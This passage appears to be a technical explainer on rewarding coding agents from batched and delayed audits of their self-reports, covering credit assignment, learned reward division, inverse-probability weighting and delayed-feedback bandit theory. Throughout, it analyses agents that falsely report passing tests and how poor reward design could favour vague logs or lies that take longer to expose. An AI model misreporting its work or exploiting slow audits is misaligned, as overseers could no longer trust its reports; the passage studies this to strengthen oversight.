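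A group baseline can also remove the signal. If all eight attempts at a task are in the same audit batch, they all get the same total and every advantage is zero. The developer should send attempts at the same task to different audit batches. Alternatively, the developer can use the average total of earlier batches as the baseline. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026), which trains on single attempts and so has no group to compare with, uses the mean reward of earlier episodes as its baseline.

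Sharing one reward among many outputs is fairly common in language-model training. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage. That advantage cannot show which tokens were responsible for the result. An audit batch extends this sharing from the tokens in one report to twenty reports.

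### When episodes in a batch are connected

The proof assumes that the other rewards do not depend on the content of report $i$. Episodes can share a task or a tool without violating this assumption. Suppose a broken test runner wrongly shows that the agent's tests passed, and all 20 reports in the batch repeat the error. None of the false reports caused another, so the average update is still correct.

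However, the noise gets much worse. If the runner breaks in one batch out of 20 and all other reports are true, $q$ is still 5%, but $S$ is −20 in 5% of batches and 0 in the rest. The variance of $S$ is then $400 \times 0.0475 = 19$ instead of 0.95.

Shared memory violates the condition. Suppose the agent's reports go into a project log that later episodes read, and one false entry, "login fix is complete", leads three later reports to repeat the claim. Using the batch total as the reward penalizes the original report for all four false claims. A developer may welcome that, since the damage was real, but the reward is no longer the target reward for one report. It can also teach the agent to write vague entries, which would get more reward than specific ones because they give later reports little to repeat wrongly.

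In other batches, the verdict may not be a sum of separate contributions, since two code changes can each work alone and fail together. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) deals with a case like this in a mobile health app that decides five times a day whether to suggest exercise. The reward is one daily measure of the user's commitment to being active, and the five decisions affect it jointly. Instead of dividing the reward, the algorithm takes the day's earlier measurements into account at each decision, such as the step count in the half hour after each suggestion. It also uses a diagram, drawn by experts, of what influences what. The researchers tested it in simulations built from a clinical trial. A developer of coding agents could similarly run the tests after each change and record the results, which would at least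 show where in the sequence the release broke.

### Pass or fail

For a pass-or-fail verdict, the obvious reward is 0 for every report in a batch that passes and −1 for every report in a batch that fails. A false report always gets −1. A true report escapes it only if the other $n-1$ reports are all true, which happens with probability

$$(1-q)^{n-1}$$

This is also the probability that one more false report changes the verdict, and it equals the difference in average reward between a true report and a false one. The developer can divide the reward by this probability to restore the difference to 1, but this also increases the noise. The table shows the effect for batches of 20.

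| Share of false reports | Chance that one more changes the verdict | Variance after rescaling | Variance with a count | Worth of one pass-or-fail verdict, in individual audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 55 | 3.2 | 0.06 |

A pass-or-fail verdict on a batch gives the weakest signal when lies are most common, which is when a developer most needs it. If lies are rare, the verdict is nearly as useful as a count of the lies, because a failed batch almost always contains exactly one. But if a fifth of all reports are false, about 99% of batches fail whether or not any particular report is true, and 500 verdicts are as useful as 29 individual audits.

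Training can therefore make false reports rarer or more common, depending on how common they already are. Suppose every report in a failed batch loses 2, the developer does not rescale, and a false denial gains the agent 1. On average, the lie adds $2(1-q)^{19}$ to the agent's penalty, which equals the gain of 1 when $q$ is about 3.6%. At $q = 3\%$ the added penalty is 1.12, so honesty earns more reward, false reports become rarer, and the added penalty rises further. At $q = 5\%$ it is 0.75, so lying earns more and the added penalty shrinks as false reports become more common. If the verdict were a count of false reports, the same lie would add 2 at any level of $q$.

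#### Free riding

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the underlying problem in work teams where only the team's output can be observed, not each member's effort. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, presents a proof that no rule for dividing the whole output among the members leads all of them to put in the efficient amount of effort. Since nobody can tell who shirked, deterring shirking requires every member's pay to fall by about the full value of the lost output. With $n$ members, total pay would have to fall by about $n$ times the lost output, but if the members share exactly what they produce, it falls only by the lost output.

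Dividing a batch's total $S$ equally among its 20 reports also leaves only a small penalty for lying. Each report gets $S/20$, so a false one lowers its own reward by only 0.05, and the agent does better by lying whenever an admission would reduce its reward by more than that. If every report instead receives the full total, one lie lowers the batch's combined reward by 20. A firm could not easily pay its workers this way, but a developer assigning training rewards has no budget to balance.

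Holmstrom's own solution was to have an outsider administer payments that do not add up to the output. Border's example of such a scheme is pass-or-fail: each member gets a fixed amount if the team's output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. It works in the model because, when everyone else does their part, any one person's shirking makes the team miss the target. But if each report in a batch of 20 has a 5% chance of being false, then for any one report, the other 19 are all true only 38% of the time.

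One set of weights writes all 20 reports, so the agent has no colleagues to exploit. Training still reproduces the problem, because each report's update uses only that episode's reward.

### Learn a division from many batches

Batch totals are correct on average but noisy. A learned division tries to reduce the noise by comparing batches. If batches that contain a certain kind of report tend to have more false reports, that kind is probably at fault. The developer trains a model that predicts a reward $\hat r_i$ for each episode, and adjusts it until the predictions for each batch add up to the verdict:

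$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(S - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

When a batch can only pass or fail, the developer can predict a probability $\hat q_i$ that each report is false and fit the product of the terms $1 - \hat q_i$ to the share of batches that pass. A sum is the wrong model here because a second false report doesn't change the verdict on a batch that already fails.

#### Randomized return decomposition

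This method grew out of work on single long episodes, in which the agent gets one reward at the end and a model divides it among the steps. The loss above has many solutions because there are far fewer totals than steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, made the choice among them less arbitrary by training the model to predict the total from a random sample of $m$ of the episode's $n$ steps, scaled up by $n/m$. They prove that this penalizes differences between predicted rewards within an episode, and that the penalty shrinks as $m$ grows. The penalty favors an even division unless the data support an uneven one.

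In the extreme case, $m = 1$, each item's predicted reward is the average total of the groups it appeared in, divided by $n$, so an item is partly blamed for false reports that were grouped with it. In the running example, reports of a kind that is always true would get −0.0475 and reports of a kind that is always false −0.0975. The true reports correctly score higher, but the gap is only a twentieth of what it should be.

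They tested the method on simulated robots learning to move, with up to 1,000 steps per episode, samples of 64 steps and 30 runs for each task. It generally beat the earlier methods, and in most tasks it also beat a variant without the penalty. The tests suited the method well because the final reward was a sum of single-step rewards, which the researchers had hidden, and because similar movements recurred thousands of times.

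#### Redistribution within bags

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, generalize the problem to episodes that consist of several stretches, or bags, each with its own total reward. They prove that if each redistributed reward depends only on its own step, and the rewards add up to the total in every bag the agent could produce, the best policies are the same as under the totals. A model that matches the totals of the bags it has seen may still have divided them wrongly. In their experiments, earlier methods did worse as bags grew longer. Their own model, which looks at both earlier and later steps in the bag before it assigns a reward, did better than the alternatives.

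*EBaReT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for a system that bids for advertising slots at the video company Kuaishou. Sales are so rare that most bids earn nothing. A second model scores how closely each bid resembles an expert's. Bids placed within a short period form a bag, and the system divides the bag's reward among them in proportion to $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is a bid's score and $\beta$ controls how uneven the division is.

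The complete system raised sales by 13.46% in a one-week live test, but the redistribution contributed little to that gain. In offline tests on seven advertising periods, removing the redistribution lowered results in five periods, one by only 0.01, and improved results in the other two. The average fell by 2.5%, and more than two-thirds of that drop came from a single period. Removing everything that relied on expert examples lowered the average by 14%.

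The rule also guarantees that the rewards add up to the batch's verdict, even if the scores are inaccurate. If it were used to assign penalties, it would penalize the reports that look most suspicious, and a total that matched the verdict would not be evidence that it had penalized the right ones.

#### Label proportions

The sum-matching loss has a flaw that work on label proportions helps to repair. For independent reports, dividing it by $n$ gives

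$$\frac{L}{n} = \text{Var}(r - \hat r) + n\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r - \hat r]\big)^2$$

whereas the squared error for individual reports is the same expression without the factor $n$. With batches of 20, sum-matching gives 20 times too much weight to predicting the right number of lies overall, compared with working out which reports they are. Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat the two parts separately. They compared their loss with four others on image recognition, particle physics and census data, with bags of up to 512 examples. It was the most accurate at every bag size, and its lead was largest when training was short. Several methods coped with moderate bags. On telling animals from machines in small photographs, all those tested were right more than 80% of the time with bags of 64.

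Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, extended the approach to any loss on yes-or-no labels. Let $y$ be 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one. Any such loss can be written as $\ell_0 + y\,\ell_1$, where $\ell_0$ is the loss if the report is true and $\ell_1$ is how much the loss changes if it is false. With a count of $k$ false reports, they replace the unknown labels in a batch by

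$$\bar\ell_0 + q\,\bar\ell_1 + \Big(\frac{k}{n} - q\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{1,i} - n\,\bar\ell_1\Big)$$

where a bar marks an average over all reports. The last term compares two deviations, whether the batch has more lies than usual and whether the model's predictions for it are unusual in the same direction. On average the expression equals the loss on individual labels, and the bound on its variance does not grow with the batch. The policy-gradient update from a batch total has the same form, with $S - b$ as one deviation and the sum of the $u_i$ as the other.

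A learned division has one real advantage over plain totals, which is that the developer can fit the dividing model to all the counts collected so far instead of using each total in only one update. After ten days that is 5,000 counts, though the older ones describe reports by older versions of the agent.

#### Ask a model that knows the verdict

Recent work on language-model agents often skips the fitting. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), a fixed model reads the log of an episode, including whether it succeeded, and assigns one probability to each step. Training adds these probabilities to the usual advantages. Scoring a fifty-step episode takes a few seconds, and the method provides a signal even when every attempt at a task has failed.

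A developer could likewise give a judge all 20 reports and the count. With the judge that is wrong on 9% of reports, a rejected report has about a 35% chance of being false and an accepted one about 0.5%. If the judge rejects two reports in a batch and the auditors count exactly one lie, those chances become 46% for each rejected report and 0.4% for each accepted one. The count therefore raises the estimated chance that each rejected report is false, even though at least one of the two is honest.

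*AttnSR* (2026) divides an episode's reward among its steps according to attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier part of its input. Attention indicates which steps mattered, but not whether they helped or hurt. The method therefore takes the sign of each step's reward from the result of the whole episode, so every step in a below-average episode gets a penalty. Applied to a batch of 20 reports with one lie, it would likewise penalize every report, and the most influential one would get the largest penalty.

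### Honest reports that resemble false ones

A model trained to divide a batch verdict can distinguish reports only by the features in its input. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) acknowledges that recovering the true immediate rewards from delayed ones alone is infeasible with current methods, and that its model relies on attention as a shortcut. A model dividing a verdict among self-reports would likely rely on their wording as a shortcut.

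Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 daily reports state that all tests pass without attaching a log. Of these, 300 are false and 700 are true. The other 9,000 include the remaining 200 false reports. If the dividing model can distinguish only these two kinds of report, its best possible fit assigns −0.30 to each report without a log and −0.022 to each of the others. These predictions add up to the correct total of −500 a day. But every report without a log loses 0.30, when the 700 true ones should lose nothing and the 300 false ones should lose 1.

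Training on these rewards would teach the agent to attach a log. That may be a good habit, but a lie would earn the same reward as a true report of the same kind, so the agent has no reason to make the claim true. More batches would make the estimate of −0.30 more precise but wouldn't fix this.

The plain batch total does not have this bias. An honest report without a log shares its batch with lies no more often than any other honest report, so on average it loses nothing extra. The developer can combine the two. Let $f_i$ be the learned reward for report $i$, from a model fitted only to other batches, and give each episode

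$$f_i + \Big(S - \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the part of the verdict that the learned division failed to predict, and it corrects $f_i$ as individual audits correct a judge's score. Rearranged, the reward is $r_i$ plus the prediction errors for the other 19 reports. Those errors don't depend on what report $i$ says, so they add noise but no bias. In this example the variance falls only from 0.95 to 0.82, because knowing which of the two kinds a report is does little to predict whether it is false. Replacing the learned division with the judge that is wrong on 2% of reports lowers the variance to 0.43.

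The model that divides the verdict should read the record of each episode as well as the agent's report. A false claim can be worded identically to an honest one, but the record shows whether the agent ran the tests.

### Design the batches

If a developer can choose how to form the batches, that choice affects the quality of the signal more than any method of dividing the verdict afterwards.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, batch size $n$ should shrink as the share of false reports $q$ rises. A reasonable limit is $n = 1/q$, at which one report has about a 0.4 chance of changing the verdict. That allows 20 episodes at $q = 5\%$ but only 5 at $q = 20\%$. At the higher rate, 10,000 reports in batches of 5 give 2,000 verdicts, worth about 1,200 individual audits. In batches of 20, the same reports give verdicts worth only 29 audits. The smaller batches therefore require four times as many checks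 but provide about 40 times the information. If verdicts instead give the number of false reports, each is worth about one individual audit at any batch size. Smaller batches also fill sooner, so verdicts arrive earlier.

The contents of a report must not influence which batch it joins. Suppose reports that admit a fault are batched for repair, and reports that deny one are batched for release. If 1% of admissions and 6% of denials are false, the other 19 reports in a batch contribute −0.19 to an admission and −1.14 to a denial. Every denial, true or not, then loses 0.95 more than an admission, and the agent learns to confess to faults that don't exist. Random assignment prevents this, and Applebaum and colleagues and Busa-Fekete and colleagues also assume random batches. Grouping by something known before the agent writes its report, such as the difficulty of the task, leaves the average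 update from batch totals correct and lets the developer use smaller batches for difficult work.

If auditors can run the check on any set of episodes, batches can overlap. For example, they could arrange 400 episodes in a square of 20 rows and 20 columns and test each row and each column as a batch. A false report makes both its row and its column fail. If 1% of reports are false, only 3% of true reports are in both a failing row and a failing column, so the 40 verdicts leave about 16 suspects, 4 of them false. Auditing those 16 individually settles all 400 reports with 56 checks in total. If 5% of reports are false, 39% of true reports are in both a failing row and a failing column, and there are about 167 suspects. Overlap gives no such advantage when verdicts are counts rather than pass or fail. Averaging each episode's two totals roughly halves the noise but takes twice as many verdicts.

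Often the best addition to batch verdicts is to audit individual reports in the batches that failed. If a batch passes and the developer can trust the verdict, all its reports are true and need no individual audits. In the running example, 64% of batches fail, so 500 individual audits cover 7.8% of the reports in failed batches instead of 5% of all reports. The weight on an audited lie falls from 20 to about 13, and the variance of the reward falls from 1.0 to 0.64. When only 1% of reports are false, 18% of batches fail, the same 500 audits cover 27% of the reports in them, and the variance falls from 0.20 to 0.036.

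Batch checks become more valuable as the agent lies less often. The combined design uses 500 batch checks and 500 individual audits a day. If both kinds take the same resources, the developer could instead audit 1,000 episodes individually. With 5% false reports, the variance would then be 0.50, which is better than the combined design's 0.64. With 1%, it would be 0.10, almost three times the combined design's variance. Some audits should still go to batches that passed, because a lie that the batch check misses would otherwise never lower the agent's reward.

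Individual audits can also correct a learned division if they are chosen at random within the batch. The learned reward then replaces the judge's score in the weighted correction. On average, the 700 honest reports without a log regain the 0.30 they lost, and the 300 false ones lose 1.

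## Handle verdicts that arrive late

The time an individual audit or batch check takes can depend on its verdict. An auditor may confirm a true report by following the evidence it cites, but needs longer to establish that a claim is false. Suppose that delays are exponentially distributed, with an average of 10 days for a true report and 20 days for a false one. The chance that a pending audit finishes in the next day then doesn't depend on how long it has already taken.

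### Store the data for a later update

When a verdict comes back, the developer has to find the episode, work out what reward the report has already received, and compute an update from it. This requires a record like the one below for every episode, including the ones no auditor will look at.

| Stored with each episode | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier, repeated in the agent's outputs (for example in each code change) | Matching a verdict to its episode |
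| Full transcript of the episode | Establishing the finding, or rechecking it |
| Exact text of the self-report | Turning the finding into a verdict |
| Probability of each token of the report when the agent wrote it | Importance ratios |
| Policy version | Counting the updates since the report |
| Audit rate, and whether the draw selected the episode | Inverse-probability weighting |
| Judge's score and version, and any reward already given | Working out what is still owed |
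| Audit batch, if there is one | Sharing a joint verdict |
| Dates of the report, the audit request and the verdict | Estimating delays |

It is easy to forget to save token probabilities, and they are hard to recover later because recomputing them requires the weights of every past version. They take little space to store. At 300 tokens per report, 10,000 reports a day would produce three million numbers, or about 12 megabytes.

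In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao and colleagues recommend logging each audit probability together with the rule that produced it and any later change to the rule. Anyone can then check the probability against the information the developer had when deciding whether to audit. They also keep the judge's original score for each case, even if the judge improves before the audit result arrives. A developer who rescored old reports with a newer judge would subtract a score that differs from the one already used in training.

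### Link a finding that has no identifier

Some findings arrive without an identifier, such as a customer's complaint about a broken export button. Iscan (2026), in *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents*, describes a rule for a similar problem. The system suggests earlier fixes to a coding agent, and it may become clear only later, when someone records a verified fix, whether a suggestion was right. The rule links that fix to an earlier suggestion and assigns the link a confidence:

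- 1.00 if the record names the suggestion's identifier;
- 0.75 if it does not, but a recent suggestion fits the session, repository, project and query;
- 0 if nothing fits, in which case the system learns nothing from the fix.

The system multiplies the reward by this confidence before learning from it. It also rejects duplicate links, which matters even more with weighted audits, where counting one verdict twice would turn a penalty of 20 into 40.

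The figure of 0.75 is a fixed setting, not a measured success rate. Even if three quarters of such links were right, multiplying by 0.75 would not correct the errors. A lie that should lose 1 would lose $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$ on average, and in the quarter of cases where the link was wrong, an honest report would lose 0.75. Iscan acknowledges the risk of misattribution. The paper's tests do not show whether uncertain links help, because the policy that learned from them ran only in the background and never changed a suggestion.

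A developer could check a sample of uncertain links by hand and treat the wrong ones as audit errors. But complaints have no known audit rate, so uncertain links are better used to improve the judge than to set rewards.

### Three ways to train in the meantime

The simplest procedure is to train on each report when its verdict comes back. After a few months this gives the right mix, because verdicts on about 475 true reports and 25 false ones return every day. Over the first 14 days, however, only 3.1% of the returned verdicts are on false reports, since verdicts on true reports come back sooner. On average, the agent is penalized for a false report about 20 updates after writing it, while the verdict on a true report takes about 10.

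Another procedure is to train only on complete cohorts, where a cohort is all the reports written on one day. The table tracks the 500 audits of one cohort.

| Days since the reports | Verdicts back | False among these | Still pending | False among these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 247 | 3.0% | 253 | 7.0% |
| 14 | 370 | 3.4% | 130 | 9.6% |
| 30 | 471 | 4.1% | 29 | 19% |
| 60 | 498 | 4.8% | 2.4 | 51% |
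| 90 | 499.7 | 4.9% | 0.3 | 83% |

Nearly all of a cohort's verdicts have arrived after 60 to 90 days. They then give an accurate estimate of the share of false reports, but for a policy that is 60 to 90 updates old.

The developer can avoid both waits by using the judge's score as a provisional reward for each report, then correcting for any difference when the audit result arrives. Training can then start immediately, but the reward includes the judge's errors until it is corrected.

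| Procedure | Updates before a reward is final | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for each verdict | about 10 for a true report, 20 for a false one | Too few false verdicts at the start |
| Complete cohorts only | 60 to 90 | Every report comes from an old policy |
| Provisional reward, then settlement | 0 for the judge's score, 10 to 20 for the settlement | The judge's errors affect training until then |

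These procedures can be combined. Provisional rewards suit training, where speed matters, and complete cohorts suit measurement, such as tracking the share of false reports or estimating how long verdicts take.

### When provisional reward and settlement add up

The judge-plus-correction estimator already consists of two parts that the developer can pay at different times:

$$\hat r = \underbrace{f}_{\text{at once}} + \underbrace{\frac{A}{p}(r - f)}_{\text{when the verdict returns}}$$

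With the judge that is wrong on 2% of reports, the provisional rewards make up −400 of the day's −500 total, and the later settlements add the other −100 on average.

This holds only if every audit eventually returns, the settlement uses the original judge's score and the original audit rate, and the developer scales the provisional reward and the settlement in the same way. Standard GRPO violates the last condition because it divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, which would differ between the two.

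A batch verdict can be handled the same way. Each report first receives its own score $f_i$, and the shared correction $S - \sum_j f_j$ follows when the count arrives.

Even when the rewards add up exactly, the updates do not. Write $u(\theta)$ for the direction that makes the report more likely when the weights are $\theta$. If the weights are $\theta_0$ at the provisional update and $\theta_1$ at the settlement, the two updates together are proportional to

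$$f\,u(\theta_0) + \frac{A}{p}(r-f)\,u(\theta_1) = \hat r\,u(\theta_0) + \frac{A}{p}(r-f)\,\big[u(\theta_1) - u(\theta_0)\big]$$

The last term is zero only if the direction has not changed. Suppose the agent chooses between a false denial and an honest admission, and a single weight sets the log-odds of denying. If $\pi$ is the probability of denying, the slope of $\log \pi$ with respect to that weight is $1 - \pi$. When the agent denies half the time, a settlement of −20 changes the weight by −10, before multiplying by the learning rate. But if the judge kept accepting denials and training has meanwhile raised their probability to 0.9, the same settlement changes the weight by only −2, so settlements have the least effect on the lies that provisional rewards have reinforced most.

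An importance ratio can account for the change in the report's probability, but it can't undo the updates made between the report and its verdict. In that time, the agent also wrote new reports under the changed policy, and training used those too.

Unsettled penalties build up considerably. On average, settlements for accepted lies total −150 a day and wait 20 days, while those for rejected true reports total +50 a day and wait 10, so at any time the developer still has to apply a net $-150 \times 20 + 50 \times 10 = -2{,}500$, five times the daily total. If training stops, these settlements never affect the weights. A developer can keep training on settlement updates alone for a couple of months, or at least audit the final model's reports before deployment without relying on their provisional rewards.

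### Correct for slow verdicts on false reports

Many pipelines close a cohort after a fixed time and ignore anything that arrives later. With a cut at 14 days, the chance that a verdict is back in time is

$$\rho_0 = 1 - e^{-14/10} \approx 0.753 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho_1 = 1 - e^{-14/20} \approx 0.503$$

for true and false reports respectively. Of the 475 audits of true reports, about 357.9 return in time, and of the 25 audits of false ones about 12.6. The share of false reports among the returned verdicts is

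$$\frac{12.6}{12.6 + 357.9} \approx 3.4\%$$

instead of 5%. If the code treats missing verdicts as favourable, the share falls to $12.6/500 \approx 2.5\%$, and a false report loses only half the intended penalty. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) describes this bias in general terms: if bad outcomes take longer to come back than good ones, the observed average is too favourable.

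Early verdicts can also exaggerate the share of false reports if a faulty code change causes a crash within hours, but the developer counts a change as sound only after a month without complaints.

#### Weight by the chance of returning in time

The correction extends inverse-probability weighting to a second source of missing results. An audit now has to take place and also return before the cut. Let $B$ be 1 if the verdict is back in time, and let $\rho_r$ be $\rho_0$ or $\rho_1$, depending on what the verdict is. The reward becomes

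$$\hat r = f + \frac{A\,B}{p\,\rho_r}(r - f)$$

A given report is audited and its verdict returns in time with probability $p\,\rho_r$. This cancels the denominator, so the average reward is $r$. The correction is possible even though $\rho_r$ depends on the outcome, because the formula uses $\rho_r$ only for verdicts that have returned, whose outcomes are known.

In the example, the 12.6 returned false verdicts count as $12.6/0.503 \approx 25$ and the 357.9 true ones as 475, which restores the 5% share of false verdicts. The settlement becomes −39.7 instead of −20 for a lie that the judge accepted, and +26.5 instead of +20 for a true report that it rejected. With weighting but no judge, the variance of the reward doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, so the cutoff loses as much precision as halving the number of audits. A developer who keeps accepting late verdicts can use the ordinary weight of 20 and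 avoid this loss.

To estimate $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$, the developer takes reports written 90 to 120 days ago, whose verdicts are almost all back, and counts how many verdicts arrived within 14 days. These thirty daily cohorts contain about 750 audited false reports, enough to estimate $\rho_1$ with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Recent cohorts would give a wrong estimate because their slowest verdicts are still missing.

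#### When the weights are wrong

These estimates describe how quickly auditors worked three months ago. If the average delay for false reports has since risen from 20 to 30 days, only 37% of verdicts on those reports arrive within 14 days. The code still divides by 0.503, so the average penalty for a lie is only 0.74.

Delays may also depend on the report. Auditors can probably check admissions faster than denials, and using separate return probabilities for the two corrects for that, but not for differences among false denials. If the verdict on a subtle lie takes 60 days on average, it has a 21% chance of returning before the cut, so even the corrected penalty is only $0.21/0.503 \approx 0.41$. Training would favour lies that take longer to expose, and the estimates of $\rho_1$, which come from old cohorts, would take months to reflect the change.

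It helps to finish old audits instead of estimating what they would have found. After 30 days, 29 of a cohort's 500 audits are still open, and after 60 days only two or three are. A developer could assign these to the most experienced auditors with a firm deadline. Treating every audit still open after 60 days as adverse would be a mistake, because nearly half of the reports being audited are true.

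#### Faults that never surface

A completed audit produces a finding, but a fault that would surface only when something breaks may never surface. Suppose that 5% of reports are false, but a fifth of those never receive an adverse verdict and the developer eventually counts them as true. Even very old cohorts then show only 4% false reports. The return probabilities describe only the faults that surfaced, so the corrected estimate is also 4%.

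If only 4% of reports were false and every fault surfaced, the developer's records would look the same. No weighting of these records can distinguish the two situations. The developer can tell them apart only by thoroughly checking a random sample of episodes, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Delayed feedback in bandit theory

The mathematical study of delayed rewards has mostly dealt with bandits, a simplified learning problem named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options and receives a random reward from the chosen one, without knowing the options' average rewards. Theorists measure the learner's performance by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. If $\mu^*$ is the best option's average reward and $\mu_{J_t}$ is that of the option chosen in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

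$$\mathfrak{R}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{J_t})$$

Choosing an option that is worse by 0.1 three hundred times, for example, gives a regret of 30.

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, consider feedback that is late, pooled and unattributed all at once. After each round, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that happen to arrive, without knowing which earlier choices produced them. If it knows the expected delay $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ and a suitable upper limit on the delay, the regret is at most of order

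$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

The delay adds a second term that does not grow with $T$. Ignoring constant factors, with two options and an average delay of 50 rounds, this second term is 100, while the first term is about 590 after 250,000 rounds and about 5,900 after 25 million. If the learner knows only the expected delay, the second term gains a factor of $\log T$.

The learner chooses the same option many times in a row, so most of the rewards that arrive during a long stretch belong to that option. Some rewards from earlier choices arrive during the stretch, and some of the stretch's own rewards arrive after it ends. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so in expectation this changes the stretch's total by at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, and its average over $n$ rounds by at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]/n$. The learner drops options that look clearly worse and tests the remaining ones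 in longer stretches.

Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated two options with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 and compared their method with one given the source of each reward. The ratio of their method's regret to the other's settled at a constant, as the theory predicts. The constant was above 1, so not having the source of each reward still increased regret.

#### Rewards that arrive in instalments

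The harm from a faulty code change may be spread over several incidents in a month. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2022) analyses losses that spread over up to $d+1$ rounds, where the learner sees only each round's total. It does not assume that an option has a fixed average loss, and it lets an opponent who knows the learner's method set all the losses in advance.

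Their learner repeats each choice for at least $2d+1$ rounds and uses only the feedback from the last $d+1$, which no longer includes losses from the previous choice. The number of repeats is random so that the opponent cannot place the losses where they do the most harm. The table compares the two settings, leaving out constant factors and, in the second row, logarithms.

| Rewards or losses | Immediate | Late, source known | Late and summed, source unknown |
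| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, with fixed averages | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | $\sqrt{KT\log T} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ | $\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ |
| Set by an opponent | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{(d+K)T}$ | $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$ |

When an opponent sets the losses, delay multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. With $d = 10$ and an unknown source, the regret is $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ times as large as with immediate feedback, however long learning continues. Provably, no method can do much better. The additive result therefore depends on each option's average reward staying the same.

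#### Delays that depend on the reward or the option

Pike-Burke and colleagues also assume that the delay is unrelated to the reward and has the same distribution for every option. Later work relaxes these assumptions. Manegueu (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, lets each option have its own delays and finds that in many cases these delays raise long-run regret by no more than a constant factor. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* provides methods for delays that depend on the reward. Their extra regret is again an added term, which depends on how long a given share of the feedback takes to return.

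The delay itself can be informative. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies the extreme case in which the delay directly reveals the payoff. If a longer delay means a lower payoff, the added term shrinks from the longest possible delay to the smallest average delay of any option. Pending audits provide a weaker signal. In the running example, a report with no verdict after 60 days is about ten times as likely to be false as an average report.

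Verdicts that never arrive can limit what the agent learns. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) covers delays that depend on the reward and may be infinite. Roughly, learning remains possible if the share of an inferior option's feedback that never arrives is smaller than the gap in average reward between that option and the best one. If the share can be as large as the gap, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, so the learner may never improve. For example, if 5% of one agent version's self-reports are false and 4% of another's are, losing 1% of verdicts could hide the entire difference.

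### Bounds that allow for pending audits

Ao and colleagues extend their method for choosing the best of several AI systems to audits that return late. The judge's scores enter the estimate immediately, and the corrections follow as audits return. Without assuming anything about what the pending audits will find, they widen the confidence interval on each side by

$$\frac{P}{pN}$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs evaluated so far, $P$ is the number of pending audits and $p$ is the lowest audit rate. Each pending audit could change the sum of the corrections by at most $1/p$, so the interval remains valid whatever the pending audits show. An earlier version of the paper by Ao and colleagues assumed for one of its results, a limit on the extra waiting time, that the delay does not depend on the outcome. The guarantee that the interval is valid never needed this assumption.

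The drawback is a wide interval. After 100 days, the running example has a million reports and about 5,250 pending audits, so the extra margin is $5{,}250/(0.05 \times 1{,}000{,}000) \approx 10.5$ percentage points, twice the share of false reports that the developer is trying to measure. Leaving out recent cohorts narrows the interval. After 14 days, a single cohort has 130 verdicts pending, so the share of false reports among its 500 audited reports could be anywhere from 2.5% to 28%. After 60 days, the range is 4.8% to 5.2%.

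The earlier version tested the method with live language models and three patterns of delay. The method chose the better system in all 60 trials, typically after no more than three extra rounds. But one system was right every time and the other about 7% of the time, so a few missing audits could hardly have changed the outcome.

A simulation in the current version is more informative because reviewing a failure takes five times as long as reviewing a success. Four systems with success rates from 50% to 70% take turns producing outputs, and one or two auditors work through a shared queue. The method uses a system's results only up to its first pending audit, so it doesn't count quick favourable verdicts before slow unfavourable ones on earlier outputs. The table shows the condition with the heavier workload. A run succeeds if it identifies a system within five percentage points of the best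 before reaching 20,000 outputs.

| Outputs audited | Successful runs, one auditor | Audits pending at the end | Successful runs, two auditors | Audits pending at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 165 of 200 | 821 | 183 of 200 | 2 |
| 70% | 16 of 200 | 6,976 | 200 of 200 | 77 |
| 100% | 0 of 200 | 13,005 | 169 of 200 | 5,177 |

With one auditor, requesting more audits produced less usable evidence, because the queue grew faster than the auditor could clear it. If the auditors in the running example could finish only 450 of the 500 daily audits, 5,000 extra audits would be waiting after 100 days, and a new audit would then take about 11 days longer to come back. The estimated return probabilities would also become outdated as the queue grew. The developer would do better to lower the audit rate to 4.5%.

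### Assumptions that language-model training breaks

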